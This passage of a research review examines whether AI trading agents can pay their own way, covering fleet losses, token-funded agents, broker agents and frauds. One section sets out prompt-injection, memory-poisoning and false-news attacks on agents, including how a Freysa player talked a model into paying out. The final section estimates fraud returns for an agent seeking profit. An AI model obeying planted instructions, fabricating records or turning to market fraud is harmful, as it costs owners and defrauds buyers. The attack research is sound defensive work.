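| Median holding time | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |

This comparison probably makes human traders look better than they are. The lab sampled only leaderboard accounts worth $1,000 to $100,000, so it would have missed many people who had already lost their money. A single week of results is also weak evidence of skill, especially when one group bets on rising prices more often than the other.

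The simulation's trading conditions were more favorable to the agents than real ones. It filled orders of any size at the current price, charged no funding payments, and liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have. The agents would probably have lost more with real money, so their loss is better established than the gap between them and human traders.

### Leverage that ignored volatility

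Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the contract's price had been moving before the agent opened the position.

| Group | Typical hourly move | Median leverage | Positions liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.31% | 5x | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| Second | 0.49% | 5x | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| Third | 0.70% | 5x | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| Fourth | 0.94% | 5x | 3.9% | −0.49% |
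| Fifth | 1.22% | 5x | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| Wildest | 1.75% | 5x | 4.3% | −0.98% |

At 5x leverage, a price move of about 20% in the wrong direction uses up the collateral. In the least volatile group, the typical hourly move of 0.31% corresponds to a daily move of 0.31% × √24, or about 1.5%, so 20% is 13 times the typical daily move. In the most volatile group, the typical daily move is 8.6%, so 20% is only 2.3 times that. To take the same risk in the most volatile group as in the least volatile, an agent would have had to cut its leverage from 5x to about 0.9x. Kelly's rule divides expected return by variance, so an agent following it would have cut its position by a factor of 32 for the same expected return.

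The agents used the same leverage everywhere because it depended mostly on their owners' settings and hardly at all on market conditions. Each step up the risk slider added about 0.4 to an agent's leverage, and when an owner wrote down a figure, the agent usually stayed close to it.

Only 205 of the 6,400 positions ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74% of gross losses. Agents that followed price trends and had their trading-frequency slider at the maximum held about 11% of the positions but had 128 of the liquidations. Trend-following agents with a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions.

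In 45% of cases, the agent calculated how far the price was from liquidation before opening a position, but then kept the same position size. Of these positions, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the rest. Barton and colleagues suggest that agents did this calculation mainly when they were planning an aggressive trade. They propose that the harness automatically reduce leverage when prices are volatile.

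### Buying what was on the screen

The harness showed each agent a short list of nine contracts: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three with the most trading. Contracts on this list made up 46.5% of the agents' choices, compared with 8.9% if they had chosen at random.

Appearing on the list must have caused much of the difference, even if listed contracts were also better opportunities. The lab compared the third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, with the fourth-biggest, which was not. The two are nearly the same kind of contract, but agents chose the third 1.75 times as often.

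Buying after a rise probably cost the agents little. The lab estimates the cost at between zero and $17,000, less than a tenth of the fleet's loss. Contracts had risen by an average of 1.4% in the four hours before an agent opened a position, and they changed by −0.07% in the next four, which is indistinguishable from zero. An agent that buys after a rise therefore has no expected gain to cover its fees.

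### Gains the agents did not keep

In 43% of the positions, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within 24 hours of the purchase or short sale. Yet about half of these positions closed at a loss, and only 13% kept at least half of the best gain available. Barton and colleagues treat this failure to keep gains as one of the fleet's main defects.

The 43% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a price that moves at random also reaches a favourable level quite often. If σ is the hourly volatility, the chance that such a price rises by at least a at some point in 24 hours is approximately

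$$P = 2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{a}{\sigma\sqrt{24}}\right)\right]$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. With a at 3% and the six volatilities in the table above, the average chance is about 42%. The agents' entries thus did hardly better than random ones, and nobody knows at the time which price will turn out to be the best. Much of the "uncaptured" gain was probably never available to a trader without foresight.

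### False entries in memory

Agents in the second fleet could keep notes between decisions, and some of the notes were wrong. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and it still cited that strategy three weeks later. Others recorded income from funding payments, although the simulation paid none.

Fabrications appeared in 13.3% of trades at the start of the memecoin tournament and in 6.1% after three weeks. In the later fleet, agents that wrote to memory more often had worse results, with a correlation of −0.20. This is weak evidence that the notes caused the losses, since an agent whose trades are going badly may have more to write about. False notes could be especially harmful to a self-funding agent, because it has no owner to notice that it is following an old plan or counting money it never received.

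### What a fixed stop and target would have saved

The lab then recalculated the positions as if each had closed automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. This improved the average result by 39 basis points per position (margin of error roughly 21 to 57), or about $20 on a $5,000 position. Around 60% of the improvement came from positions that would otherwise have ended in liquidation.

A stop-loss limits the loss on a bad trade but doesn't give the agent an edge. Barton and colleagues tested 16 exit rules, and even the best lost an average of 9.5 basis points per position, though its margin of error included a small profit.

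The size of the improvement may also depend on the period. If prices move at random, no exit rule changes the average result before costs. But most of the agents' positions were bets on a rise, and bitcoin fell 20% in June, according to price data from Naja and colleagues. In a falling market, closing such positions sooner reduces losses. Part of the fleet's loss could also be due to this fall rather than to poor judgement.

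In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions had no stop order to close them automatically, because the system had hit its limit on such orders. The lab wants the software to open each position and place its stop order in a single step, so that an agent can never hold a position without one.

### Three models with equal results

To test whether a better model might have avoided these losses, the lab used the same replay of 416 trading situations that supplied its prices per decision. It gave two Qwen models and Claude Fable 5 the information an agent had seen at the time, then measured how far each model's choice fell short of the best available in hindsight.

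The three models' average shortfalls ranged from 263.3 to 264.4 basis points, and the differences were well within the margin of error. When the lab required a trade, the models' picks ranked between the 48.6th and 50.8th percentile of the available choices, while random picks would average the 50th. The three models made equally good decisions because none of them could predict which contracts would do well.

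The models differed in consistency. When the lab repeated a situation, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of trade in 35% of cases, far less often than the Qwen models. An owner might prefer a more predictable agent, but in this test greater consistency did not lead to higher earnings.

The replay covered only seven days of short-term crypto trading, and two of the three models came from the same family. The models could not search for more information or write their own software. The replay is good evidence that paying 25 times as much for a model would not have rescued this fleet, but weaker evidence about what a strong model could do with more freedom.

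### What thousands of accounts can show

A contest usually gives each model one account, so nobody can tell how much of the result was luck. A fleet can run the same agent many times. When the lab gave groups of agents identical instructions, their results still differed by about $3,500. In another test, the same agent lost $88 on one schedule and gained $21 on another set 15 minutes apart, so a contest lead of that size would not be evidence of skill.

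Across the large fleet, agents' rankings in one period had a correlation of only 0.02 with their rankings in the next, so an owner who switched to the previous period's best agent would have gained nothing on average. No group of agents made a statistically reliable profit, whether the lab sorted them by strategy, instructions or joining date.

Positions opened on the same day are affected by the same market moves, so they are not independent evidence. Barton and colleagues found that ignoring this makes margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow, which means the 6,400 positions provide about as much evidence as 1,000 independent ones. Nearly all the active agents ran on the same model, and ordinary customers configured them, so the results do not show what an expert could have achieved.

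DX Research Group built and ran both systems. It recommends that builders improve the harness and then train models on records like its own, which suits its business. But it also published large losses and withdrew three earlier findings, including two claims that a particular group of agents was profitable, so its account of the losses is more credible than its recommendation for ending them.

### A small fleet with a small profit

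Hygentra AI's four crypto agents are the main counterexample. Naja and colleagues report an average profit of 0.05% after fees across all 2,627 trades. With $1,000 in every trade, the agents would have made about $1,310 in six and a half months, enough to cover the running costs of a cheap agent. Nearly every position had a stop-loss and a profit target from the start, in line with the DX results.

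The overall profit depended on one agent, which bet on price reversals and would have made about $1,490 with $1,000 in each of its 178 trades. The other three together would have lost about $180, because the momentum agent's losses outweighed the small profits of the other two. The results are mostly simulated and leave out funding payments. All four agents lost money in calm, rising markets, the most common condition during the test. The overall profit could easily be luck, since it depends so heavily on one strategy over a single market fall and recovery.

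### Agents that live on their own tokens

Some agents get their money by issuing and selling a token. Suppose an agent sells $20,000 of its tokens to its followers. It can then cover running costs of $1,000 a year for 20 years without making a profitable trade. The buyers mostly hope to resell the tokens at a higher price.

In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu and colleagues selected ten prominent investment agents from more than 1,900 crypto projects with an AI label. Only three actively traded pooled funds: ai16z, Axelrod and the models in Alpha Arena. Two used passive strategies, and the other five gave advice or simulated trades. Even where an agent's transactions were public, the researchers could not tell whether a program or a person had started them.

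The developers of ElizaOS, the software behind ai16z, told the researchers that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. The team at Virtuals, a platform where people had launched more than 17,000 agents, said few of them could do advanced trading.

Investors nevertheless valued some of these agents' tokens at hundreds or thousands of times the money the agents managed. The peaks in the table did not always fall on the same day.

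| Agent | Peak value of all its tokens | Peak value of its treasury | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | $2.72 billion | $23.0 million | 118 |
| Aiccelerate DAO | $275 million | $172,000 | 1,600 |
| Vader AI | $143 million | $27,500 | 5,200 |
| Axelrod | $22.7 million | $2,244 | 10,100 |
| kotopia | $1.11 million | $1.07 million | 1.04 |

Axelrod presents itself as a trading fund, but at its peak it would have needed a 45% return to earn $1,000 in a year. Its token, worth $22.7 million, could provide far more, as long as people kept buying it.

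The creators of ai16z funded it by selling its token, and its treasury then bought other small tokens. One holder of the ai16z token made $158 million, but only 26% of the 323,320 wallets in the study that had held it made a profit, and the median wallet lost about $4.

Truth Terminal, the chatbot with a social-media following, got most of its money from a memecoin called GOAT and some from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Yu and colleagues classify it as an adviser rather than a trader. Its fame attracted buyers much more than its trading record did. Its treasury had lost money by the latest count, while GOAT's holders as a group were $24.1 million ahead.

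Across 11 such projects, the treasuries were up $34.3 million on paper by the end of February 2026, while the 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' tokens were down $191.7 million. About 62% of the wallets lost money. Among those that gained, the top 1% took 81% of the profits. The tokens had fallen by an average of 93% from their highest prices, while the largest fall in Solana's own currency during the study was 54%.

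The treasuries' gain is uncertain. The treasuries held mostly obscure tokens, whose prices would drop if a treasury tried to sell. Yu and colleagues also inferred trades from changes in each wallet's daily balance, so they counted tokens moved to another wallet as sold at that day's price. ai16z's treasury held only about $139,000 at the end of November 2025, so most of its peak value had been lost or moved elsewhere.

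Naja and colleagues object that these figures describe a token market and cannot be used to judge whether any agent traded well. This is a fair objection to treating the holders' losses as evidence against trading agents, and it applies equally to treating the fortunes that a few agents made as evidence for them.

A token can still cover an agent's expenses, and a few agents have earned many times what they needed this way. But the income depends on attention, which tends to fade, and a copy of the agent would have to find new buyers. Two of the study's three authors work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and the third works at Ava Labs, a blockchain developer. They describe the losses as signs of an immature market that better standards could improve. Their employers would benefit if investors agreed, so the losses they document deserve more weight than their optimism.

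### Agents at ordinary brokers

Large brokers began letting the public trade through AI agents in 2026. In May, Robinhood (2026) announced that customers of its US trading app could connect their own agents to a separate account and let them trade shares. According to The Information, customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July. Finder notes that agents can now also trade options and crypto on Robinhood, and that Webull, a rival broker, lets them trade futures.

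Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that the number of accounts had passed 150,000 by late September. Robinhood then gave all its roughly 29 million customers access to built-in agents, which run on OpenAI and Anthropic models. Customers can instruct an agent in plain English or set up a "Loop", in which the agent checks the market on a schedule and trades when certain conditions are met. Customers must approve each trade unless they turn this setting off, according to Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*.

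Roberts also reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a day. That would be about 200 for each of the 150,000 accounts, so the figure probably includes requests for prices and other data, not only trades.

Neither Robinhood's announcement nor Roberts's article gives the customers' returns. The number of accounts shows that people want trading agents, but not whether the agents make money. *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026), a column carried by Advisor Perspectives, points out that most people who trade individual shares already lose money or trail the market. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, says the company is giving customers tools that only hedge funds, banks and trading firms used to have, but those firms also have private data, lower costs and access to other people's orders.

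The broker can profit even if its customers don't, because market makers pay it for their orders and more trading usually brings in more money. Robinhood also plans to charge for the use of most models, though OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Luna is free until the end of the year. Robinhood's executives expect the cost to be negligible for most transactions, but it might not be for a small account. A charge of $5 a month would take 6% of a $1,000 balance each year, which could be most of what the money would earn in a share fund.

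Roberts suggests that many agents could buy or sell the same asset at the same time. The memecoin tournament had this problem on a small scale. The share prices of large companies are much harder to move than memecoin prices, but Robinhood's customers choose among only a few models, and many may give them similar instructions.

An agent could not use these services without an owner. Under Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a customer must have an individual account in good standing before opening one for an agent, and is responsible for every trade the agent places.

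## Losses to counterparties who deceive trading agents

Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) found that four rival US platforms, like Robinhood, leave the customer to bear the loss if an agent makes a bad trade. The insurance for customers of failed brokers doesn't cover an agent's mistakes either. An agent with its own crypto wallet is even more exposed, because it can send its money to anyone, it reads text written by strangers, and no person checks its transfers, which no bank can reverse.

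People can exploit a trading agent by hiding instructions in what it reads, planting false entries in its memory, feeding it false news or prices, or predicting its trades and placing their own first.

### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the web pages it reads as one stream of text, so it can mistake a stranger's sentence for an instruction. Exploiting this is called prompt injection. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, tried it on ElizaOS, the software behind ai16z. They connected a bot to a wallet and a social-media account, then replied to one of its posts asking for 0.001 ether. The bot paid, first on a test network and then with real ether. The same request failed after they changed the software to label outside text as data rather than instructions.

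Hidden instructions can also change an agent's trades. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a team of agents, running on GPT-4.1 models, that decided each day whether to buy, sell or hold bitcoin and shares in four large US companies. The test covered the first quarter of 2026, after the models' training data ended. When the attacker wanted the agents to buy, instructions hidden in a tenth of the social-media posts changed 24% of "sell" and "hold" decisions to "buy". When the attacker wanted them to sell, the instructions changed 30% of "buy" and "hold" decisions to "sell".

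A model can refuse hundreds of requests to release money and still grant the next one. In the Freysa contests, which began in late 2024, players paid to send messages to a model that controlled a prize fund. In the first contest, the model had instructions never to release the money. According to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, 195 players made 482 attempts before one of them got the model to pay out by telling it that its payout function was for approving incoming money. The winner's last message cost about $449 and won $47,316. The next two contests paid $12,920 and $20,843.

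Even if each message has only a 0.1% chance of succeeding, 1,000 independent messages have a 63% chance of emptying the wallet, and attackers can learn from each other's failures. Freysa's players had to pay for each message, whereas anyone can reply to a social-media bot for free. But Freysa was a game that invited attacks on an older model, so it is weak evidence of how often a current trading agent would lose money this way.

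### False entries in memory

An attacker can also plant false notes like the ones DX Research Group's agents wrote on their own. The ElizaOS bot kept its conversations from every platform in one memory. Patlan and colleagues sent it a message on the chat service Discord that contained a false record and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The bot answered the question and stored the whole message. When someone on another platform later asked it to send ether, it sent the ether to the researchers' address instead. Labelling outside text as data did not prevent this, because the false record looked like part of the bot's own history.

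They then built CrAIBench, a benchmark of more than 150 blockchain tasks such as transfers and trades, and tested four models on it. Prompt injection almost never worked on the strongest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but false memories worked 55.1% of the time. The researchers put the false entries directly into the memory, so the figure measures how often the attack succeeds once an attacker has planted one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be less vulnerable.

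A false record of an agent's own holdings can do even more damage. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) replayed a month of US share prices to agents that started with $5,000. One agent kept receiving reports that it still held shares it had already sold, so it kept selling them. This built up a large bet on falling prices in a rising market, and the agent lost 61% of its money. Another agent, which received reports that it held nothing, kept buying and made more than it had without the attack. Such tampering requires access to the agent's software, so it is closer to a break-in than to deception.

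### False news and prices

An attacker without access to the agent can publish false news where the agent will read it. Yan and colleagues compared three runs of an agent that chose its own tools and trades.

| What the agent read | Return over the month | Profit on $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No news | 7.8% | $390 |
| Real news | 11.6% | $580 |
| Real and fabricated news | 5.3% | $263 |

The agent would have done better with no news than with a feed that contained fabrications. Over many months, reading the news would still have been better than ignoring it unless more than about 60% of months were like the one with fabrications. However, this comparison rests on one month and leaves out trading costs. Wang's much larger benchmark showed no clear benefit from news, and if news adds nothing, even occasional fabrications make reading it worse than ignoring it.

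False prices misled the agent too. When a compromised data tool showed Microsoft down 61% and Apple down 60%, the agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. Checking a second price source would have shown that the prices were false.

Na and colleagues found that a few false articles do most of the harm. When they replaced 10% of the news with fabricated articles that favoured buying, 19% of the decisions open to change became "buy". Replacing 80% raised this only to 31%.

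Tricking an agent into changing its decision often costs it no money, because an order to sell does nothing if the agent holds no shares. In Na and colleagues' simulation, the typical successful attack with false news or hidden instructions left a $100,000 account unchanged. Sustained attacks did more harm. Without an attack, a version of the system in which three analysts voted beat buying and holding by 12.3 percentage points over the quarter. False news cut this lead to 0.3 points, and hidden instructions eliminated it. Losing that lead would cost a $10,000 account about $1,200 over the three months.

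### Trading ahead of a predictable agent

A rival who can predict an agent's trades can profit from the agent's research without deceiving it, by making the same trades first. This is called front-running. Suppose a pool holds 10,000 tokens and $100,000, so the quoted price is $10, and an agent correctly predicts that the token will be worth $15 tomorrow. Ignoring fees, the agent can buy 500 tokens for $5,263 and make $2,237. If a rival buys 500 tokens first, the agent pays $5,848 for its 500 and makes $1,652. If the rival buys 1,500 first, the agent makes only $147.

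*The CoinAlg Bind* (Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues, 2026) studies "CoinAlgs", trading algorithms that a group of investors shares. Anyone can front-run a public algorithm, while insiders such as the developers can front-run a secret one at the investors' expense. A CoinAlg therefore cannot guarantee fairness to its users without losing profit to arbitrage.

Their definition of privacy compares what the public expects with what the algorithm does. Let π be the true probabilities of its possible trades in a market state S, and π̂ the probabilities that the public can work out in advance. The algorithm is private to degree ε if, for any finite set M of market states,

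$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{S\in M}\delta(\hat{\pi}_S,\pi_S)\ \geq\ \varepsilon$$

where δ is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no trade in common. Fábrega and colleagues prove that if an insider can extract more money from the algorithm's trades than a member of the public can, ε must be above zero. The reverse need not hold, since some secrets are worthless to a trader.

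In a single round, a public algorithm can avoid losses by refusing to pay more than slightly above the current price, so that its order fails if anyone buys first. Over many rounds, however, a rival can threaten to push the price past that limit every time and block all the algorithm's trades. Carrying out the threat costs the rival money, so it must commit itself in advance, for example through a program on the blockchain. The algorithm then earns more by accepting a worse price and letting the rival take a share.

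Fábrega and colleagues also simulated an algorithm with perfect foresight, using a year of prices from a decentralised exchange. In one example, a front-runner who copied its trades took nearly all of its profit. Sandwich trades reduced the profit by 27.6%. Even a leak that revealed only whether the algorithm would buy or sell next reduced it by 17.8%.

The simulated front-runner did not target trades that barely moved the price, because buying and selling would have cost it about 0.1% in fees. A small agent trading in a large pool therefore runs little risk of being front-run, but the obscure tokens where it has the best chance of an edge usually trade in small pools.

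In regulated finance, firms can keep their algorithms secret because the law deters insiders from exploiting clients. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* predicts that crypto algorithms will also stay private, but without that legal protection. A self-funding agent has no outside investors to exploit, but whoever runs its server or supplies its model may be able to see its plans. A rival could also run the same model on the same data, though this might not reveal much about a single agent, since the Qwen models in DX Research Group's replay usually changed their trade when asked again.

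### Theft, break-ins and plain error

News reports often group very different losses together as AI agents being tricked.

| Case | Amount | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Freysa, first three contests | $81,079 in prizes | Players persuaded the model |
| AIXBT, March 2025 | 55.5 ether, about $106,200 | An intruder used the agent's control panel |
| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | Tokens valued at $250,000 to $450,000 | The agent misread its own balance |

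AIXBT is an agent that comments on crypto markets. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, an intruder reportedly got into its control panel and queued two prompts telling it to send ether. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) also describes unauthorised access to the panel. Na and colleagues cite the case as an example of hostile inputs steering an agent. But even a model that rejected all instructions from strangers would probably have followed these prompts, because they came through its owner's controls. The remedy would have been better security for the panel.

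Lobstar Wilde, an agent with a wallet and a social-media account, often gave small sums to strangers who begged for money. Its owner, pashpashpash, explains in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* that the agent's session crashed because the name of a software tool exceeded a 200-character limit. The new session had no record that the wallet already held 5% of the supply of a token that a stranger had created in the agent's name. The agent bought about $300 of the token for a man who said his uncle needed treatment. When it checked its balance, it mistook all 52 million tokens in the wallet for the new purchase and sent them all.

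The owner thinks the man invented his story, but it only persuaded the agent to give him $300. The agent sent the rest by mistake. Finder puts the loss at about $250,000, the agent's own figure, while the owner says $450,000. Both figures may be higher than what the tokens would have sold for, since selling 5% of a token's supply would lower its price. The publicity brought in trading fees, and by the end of the day the wallet held over $300,000, up from $50,000 three days earlier. Most agents could not count on publicity to offset such a loss.

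These cases are too few to give a yearly rate of theft, and owners have little reason to publicise their losses.

### What protection costs

The surest defence is to stop the model from sending money, but then it cannot pay for its server. Another is to require a person's approval, which a self-funding agent cannot get. Robinhood limits losses by giving each agent a separately funded account. An independent agent could similarly keep part of its money where the model cannot access it, but it could not trade with that part.

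Retraining the model worked best against false memories. Patlan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on examples of such attacks, which reduced the attacks' success rate on simple tasks from 85.1% to 1.7%. The model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. Written warnings stopped only about 30% of the attacks. However, the retrained model was tested only on single-step tasks, against attacks similar to those in its training. Operators who rent a closed model may be unable to retrain it.

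In Na and colleagues' tests, majority voting made false news less likely to cause a sale but more likely to cause a purchase. When the false news reached one of three analysts, attempts to cause a sale succeeded 0.7% of the time, compared with 5.6% when a single agent weighed all the reports. Attempts to cause a purchase succeeded 44.2% of the time with voting and 23.6% without it. On many days one of the honest analysts already favoured buying, so one corrupted vote was enough for a majority.

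Caution can also mean missed gains. Yan and colleagues tested an agent that followed fixed steps and kept only about a fifth of its money invested. It held up well against false news, but without an attack it made 0.9% in a month when the more flexible agent made 7.8%. On $5,000, that is a difference of about $345. Part of this gap comes from holding fewer shares in a rising market, so it would be smaller in a flat one.

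### The return an agent needs if it might lose everything

Suppose an agent has a chance h each year of losing its whole bankroll to theft. To earn an average return of m, it needs a return r in the years without a theft:

$$(1-h)(1+r)=1+m, \qquad r=\frac{1+m}{1-h}-1$$

With $10,000 and running costs of $1,000 a year, m has to be at least 10%.

| Yearly chance of total loss | Return needed in a year without theft | Chance of lasting five years without theft |
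|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 11.1% | 95% |
| 3% | 13.4% | 86% |
| 10% | 22.2% | 59% |
| 20% | 37.5% | 33% |

A highly profitable trader could absorb a 3% annual risk of losing everything to theft, but that risk would make living on interest impractical. It would cut the average return on an Aave deposit from 3.54% to 0.43%, and raise the capital needed to earn $1,000 a year from about $28,200 to about $230,000. This risk is separate from the risk of ruin through bad trades. Extra capital does not reduce it, and may even increase it by attracting more thieves.

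### Whether copies share a weakness

If 100 copies of an agent each face an independent 3% annual risk of losing their money to an attack, about three will lose it in a typical year. If they share a weakness that lets one attack work on all of them, there is a 3% chance each year that all 100 lose their money at once. Attackers also have more reason to look for a shared weakness. An attack that costs $5,000 to develop is not worth using on one wallet with $500, but it could take $50,000 from 100 of them.

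The closest evidence comes from repeated runs of Na and colleagues' GPT-4.1 tests. The attacks that worked best in one run also worked best in the others, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96, and success rates differed by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Copies of one model therefore seem vulnerable to the same kinds of attack, though this does not show that a particular message would fool every copy. Weaknesses varied between models. In a version of the test where the analysts revised their reports after reading each other's, false news meant to cause a sale succeeded 1.7% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 29.0% with Qwen.

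Running copies on several models would therefore reduce the shared risk, but not if they used the same software or memory. Yu and colleagues identify ElizaOS and Virtuals as the two dominant frameworks for crypto agents, so a flaw in either could expose many agents with different owners and models.

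## Returns from market manipulation and fraud

Most trading agents have earned poor returns from honest trading, so an agent built only to increase its balance might turn to fraud itself. Whether fraud would pay better depends on what a typical attempt earns, which can be far less than the sums that make the news.

### Pump-and-dump schemes

In a pump-and-dump, organisers buy an obscure asset, persuade other people to buy it, and sell to them as the price rises. Crypto organisers usually gather followers on the messaging service Telegram and name the coin at a set time. *The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme* (Xu and Livshits, 2018) traced 412 of these events over eight months. It estimates that organisers made about $1.1 million from the 348 events with price data, or about $3,300 per pump, and earned an 18% return on their own money.

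Three-quarters of the profit came from 51 pumps on the large exchange Binance. Organisers there made an average profit of about $16,700 per pump, and the estimated return of 15% implies that they put in around $111,000 each time. On the small exchange Yobit, they put in about $600 and made about $310 per pump. These figures are estimates because the exchanges' data did not identify traders. Xu and Livshits assumed that organisers bought just before the announcement and supplied all the coins that others bought as the price rose.

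In one closely studied pump, the price tripled, peaking 18 seconds after the first announcement, and fell below its starting level within four minutes. The largest of the channels involved had 12,333 members, but there were only 322 trades. Buyers spent about one bitcoin in total, or roughly $6,000, which is the most the organisers could have taken.

Later work suggests that a few large successes raise the average profit. In the main scenario of *Microstructure and Manipulation* (2025), the average insider profit was 26 times the median. The median return was over 100%, but on very little money, because organisers choose coins that hardly anyone trades. According to *Pump, Dump, and then What?* (2023), pumped coins fell 30% relative to the wider market over the year after the pump.

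### Tokens that buyers cannot resell

Many organisers have since moved to a simpler fraud. Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues (2026), in *Pump-and-Dump meets Honeypot Tokens*, examined 3,677 events that Telegram channels advertised as pumps on decentralised exchanges between 2021 and January 2025. In 71.5% of them, the token's code let ordinary people buy but not sell. The rest were genuine pumps, and nearly all took place before June 2022.

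| Participant | Share who gained | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Creators of rigged tokens | 99.3% | $2,702 |
| Buyers of rigged tokens | 13.7% | −$94 |
| Early buyers in genuine pumps | 60.4% | $202 |
| Late buyers in genuine pumps | 13.4% | −$73 |

Four in ten early buyers lost money, even though many of them were probably organisers, because anyone else holding the coin could sell first. Rigged tokens remove that risk, and their creators lost only about $10 in transaction fees when a token failed.

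The 99.3% success rate overstates how easy this is. It covers only tokens that a channel with an audience had already promoted, and the profit figures exclude the cost of gathering that audience. Xu and Livshits found that organisers typically waited until they had more than 1,000 members. More than half of the channels that still existed had been silent for a month, possibly because followers leave after losing money a few times.

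### Abandoned tokens

In a "rug pull", a token's creator attracts buyers and then withdraws the money from its trading pool or sells a large holding, which leaves the token worthless. Most creators start without an audience, so records of rug pulls give a better idea of how often fraud fails.

*Token Spammers, Rug Pulls, and SniperBots* (2022) identified 266,340 such operations on BNB Chain, a cheap blockchain launched by Binance, and 21,594 on Ethereum. Only 39.1% made a profit on BNB Chain, compared with 61.9% on Ethereum. If s is the share that succeed, G the average gain from a success and c the cost of an attempt, the expected profit is

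$$sG - (1-s)c$$

Without any faked trading, G was 0.11 BNB and c was 0.03 BNB, so an average attempt on BNB Chain earned about 0.025 BNB, or $7 at June 2022 prices. The same calculation for Ethereum gives about $1,430. Buyers there spent an average of about $360 per trade, compared with $3 on BNB Chain.

The creator also needs capital but gets most of it back. In one BNB Chain operation, the creator put about $7,180 into the pool and left two hours later with an extra $958 from a dozen buyers.

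The most recent large study, *From Hype to Collapse* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers Solana in the first half of 2025. It classified 76,469 of 100,063 new tokens as rug pulls and traced at least $151 million to 7,322 addresses. The median take was about 6 SOL (around $1,000 at the time) for frauds paid in Solana's own currency and $38 for those paid in stablecoins.

Organised groups did not necessarily do much better. The 78 large groups in the study made an average of $56,504, but the median was $5,052. The median group was responsible for about 48 tokens, so it made roughly $100 per token. These figures leave out most tokens from Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a Solana token in seconds, because few of them reach an ordinary exchange.

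A small number of operators account for a large share of rug pulls and token launches. On BNB Chain, 114 addresses carried out 19.1% of the rug pulls, and one of them carried out 16,102. On Pump.fun, *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026) found that the top 0.1% of creator wallets made 26.6% of all launches, while the median wallet made one. An agent that launched tokens in bulk would compete with scripts that already do this at almost no cost.

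### Wash trading and spoofing

A wash trader buys from and sells to itself to make an asset look popular. In *Crypto Wash Trading* (2023), Lin William Cong and co-authors estimated that such trades made up over 70% of reported volume on unregulated crypto exchanges, on average. The trades moved the exchanges up in published rankings, which attracts customers. Wash trading only costs fees on its own, so like advertising, it is profitable only if it attracts enough business.

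Wash trading may make other frauds more profitable. Successful rug pulls that used it gained an average of 0.25 BNB or 12 ether, compared with 0.11 BNB or 1.34 ether for those that didn't, but rug pulls with wash trading were no more likely to succeed. Creators may have spent more on tokens that already looked promising, so the fake trades may not explain the whole difference.

The blockchain-tracing company Chainalysis reported in 2022 on 262 people who had repeatedly sold digital collectibles to themselves, a practice called wash trading. Most of them, 152, lost a combined total of about $417,000 because transaction fees exceeded what they gained from real buyers. The other 110 made a combined $8.9 million.

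Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, so that others misjudge supply or demand. Evidence on its returns comes mainly from people who were caught, so it doesn't show how much an average spoofer makes or how many fail. Michael Coscia, a US futures trader, made about $1.4 million in less than three months in 2011. Regulators made him give up the profit and pay fines, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million over spoofing by its traders, more than five times the $172 million it gave up as profit. Both cases involved futures exchanges, where an agent with only a crypto wallet could not open an account.

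### Fraud beside honest strategies

The table compares these results with honest ones from earlier sections. The last column shows what an agent would need in order to earn $1,000 if it did as well as the average.

| Source of income | Average result | Share without a profit | Needed to earn $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organising pumps, 2018–19 | $3,300 per pump | Not measured | One pump, with about $18,000 |
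| Rigged tokens with a Telegram audience | $2,702 each | 0.7% | One token |
| Rug pulls on Ethereum, to 2022 | $1,430 each | 38.1% | One attempt |
| Rug pulls on BNB Chain, to 2022 | $7 each | 60.9% | About 135 attempts |
| Lending USDC on Aave | 3.54% a year | Not measured | $28,200 for a year |
| Hygentra AI's crypto agents | 0.05% per trade | One agent in four | 2,000 trades of $1,000 |
| Exchanging NO contracts on Polymarket, early 2026 | 8 cents (median) | Not measured | 12,500 exchanges |
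| Agents in the memecoin tournament | 8% loss | 83.8% | Impossible at this result |

Fraudsters with an audience earned far more than an agent with a few thousand dollars could earn from any honest strategy. Those without an audience earned less, and on BNB Chain they made only a few dollars per attempt. The average earnings from fraud do not subtract the cost of promotion or any money that the authorities later seized.

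### Why competition does not remove the profit

The efficient-market argument concerns traders who try to forecast prices from information that others also have. The organiser of a pump does not need a forecast, because they decide which coin will rise and when. In Fama's terms this is private information, so profiting from it is not evidence against the weaker forms of the efficient-market hypothesis. Profit from a rigged token does not depend on the market price at all, because buyers cannot sell it.

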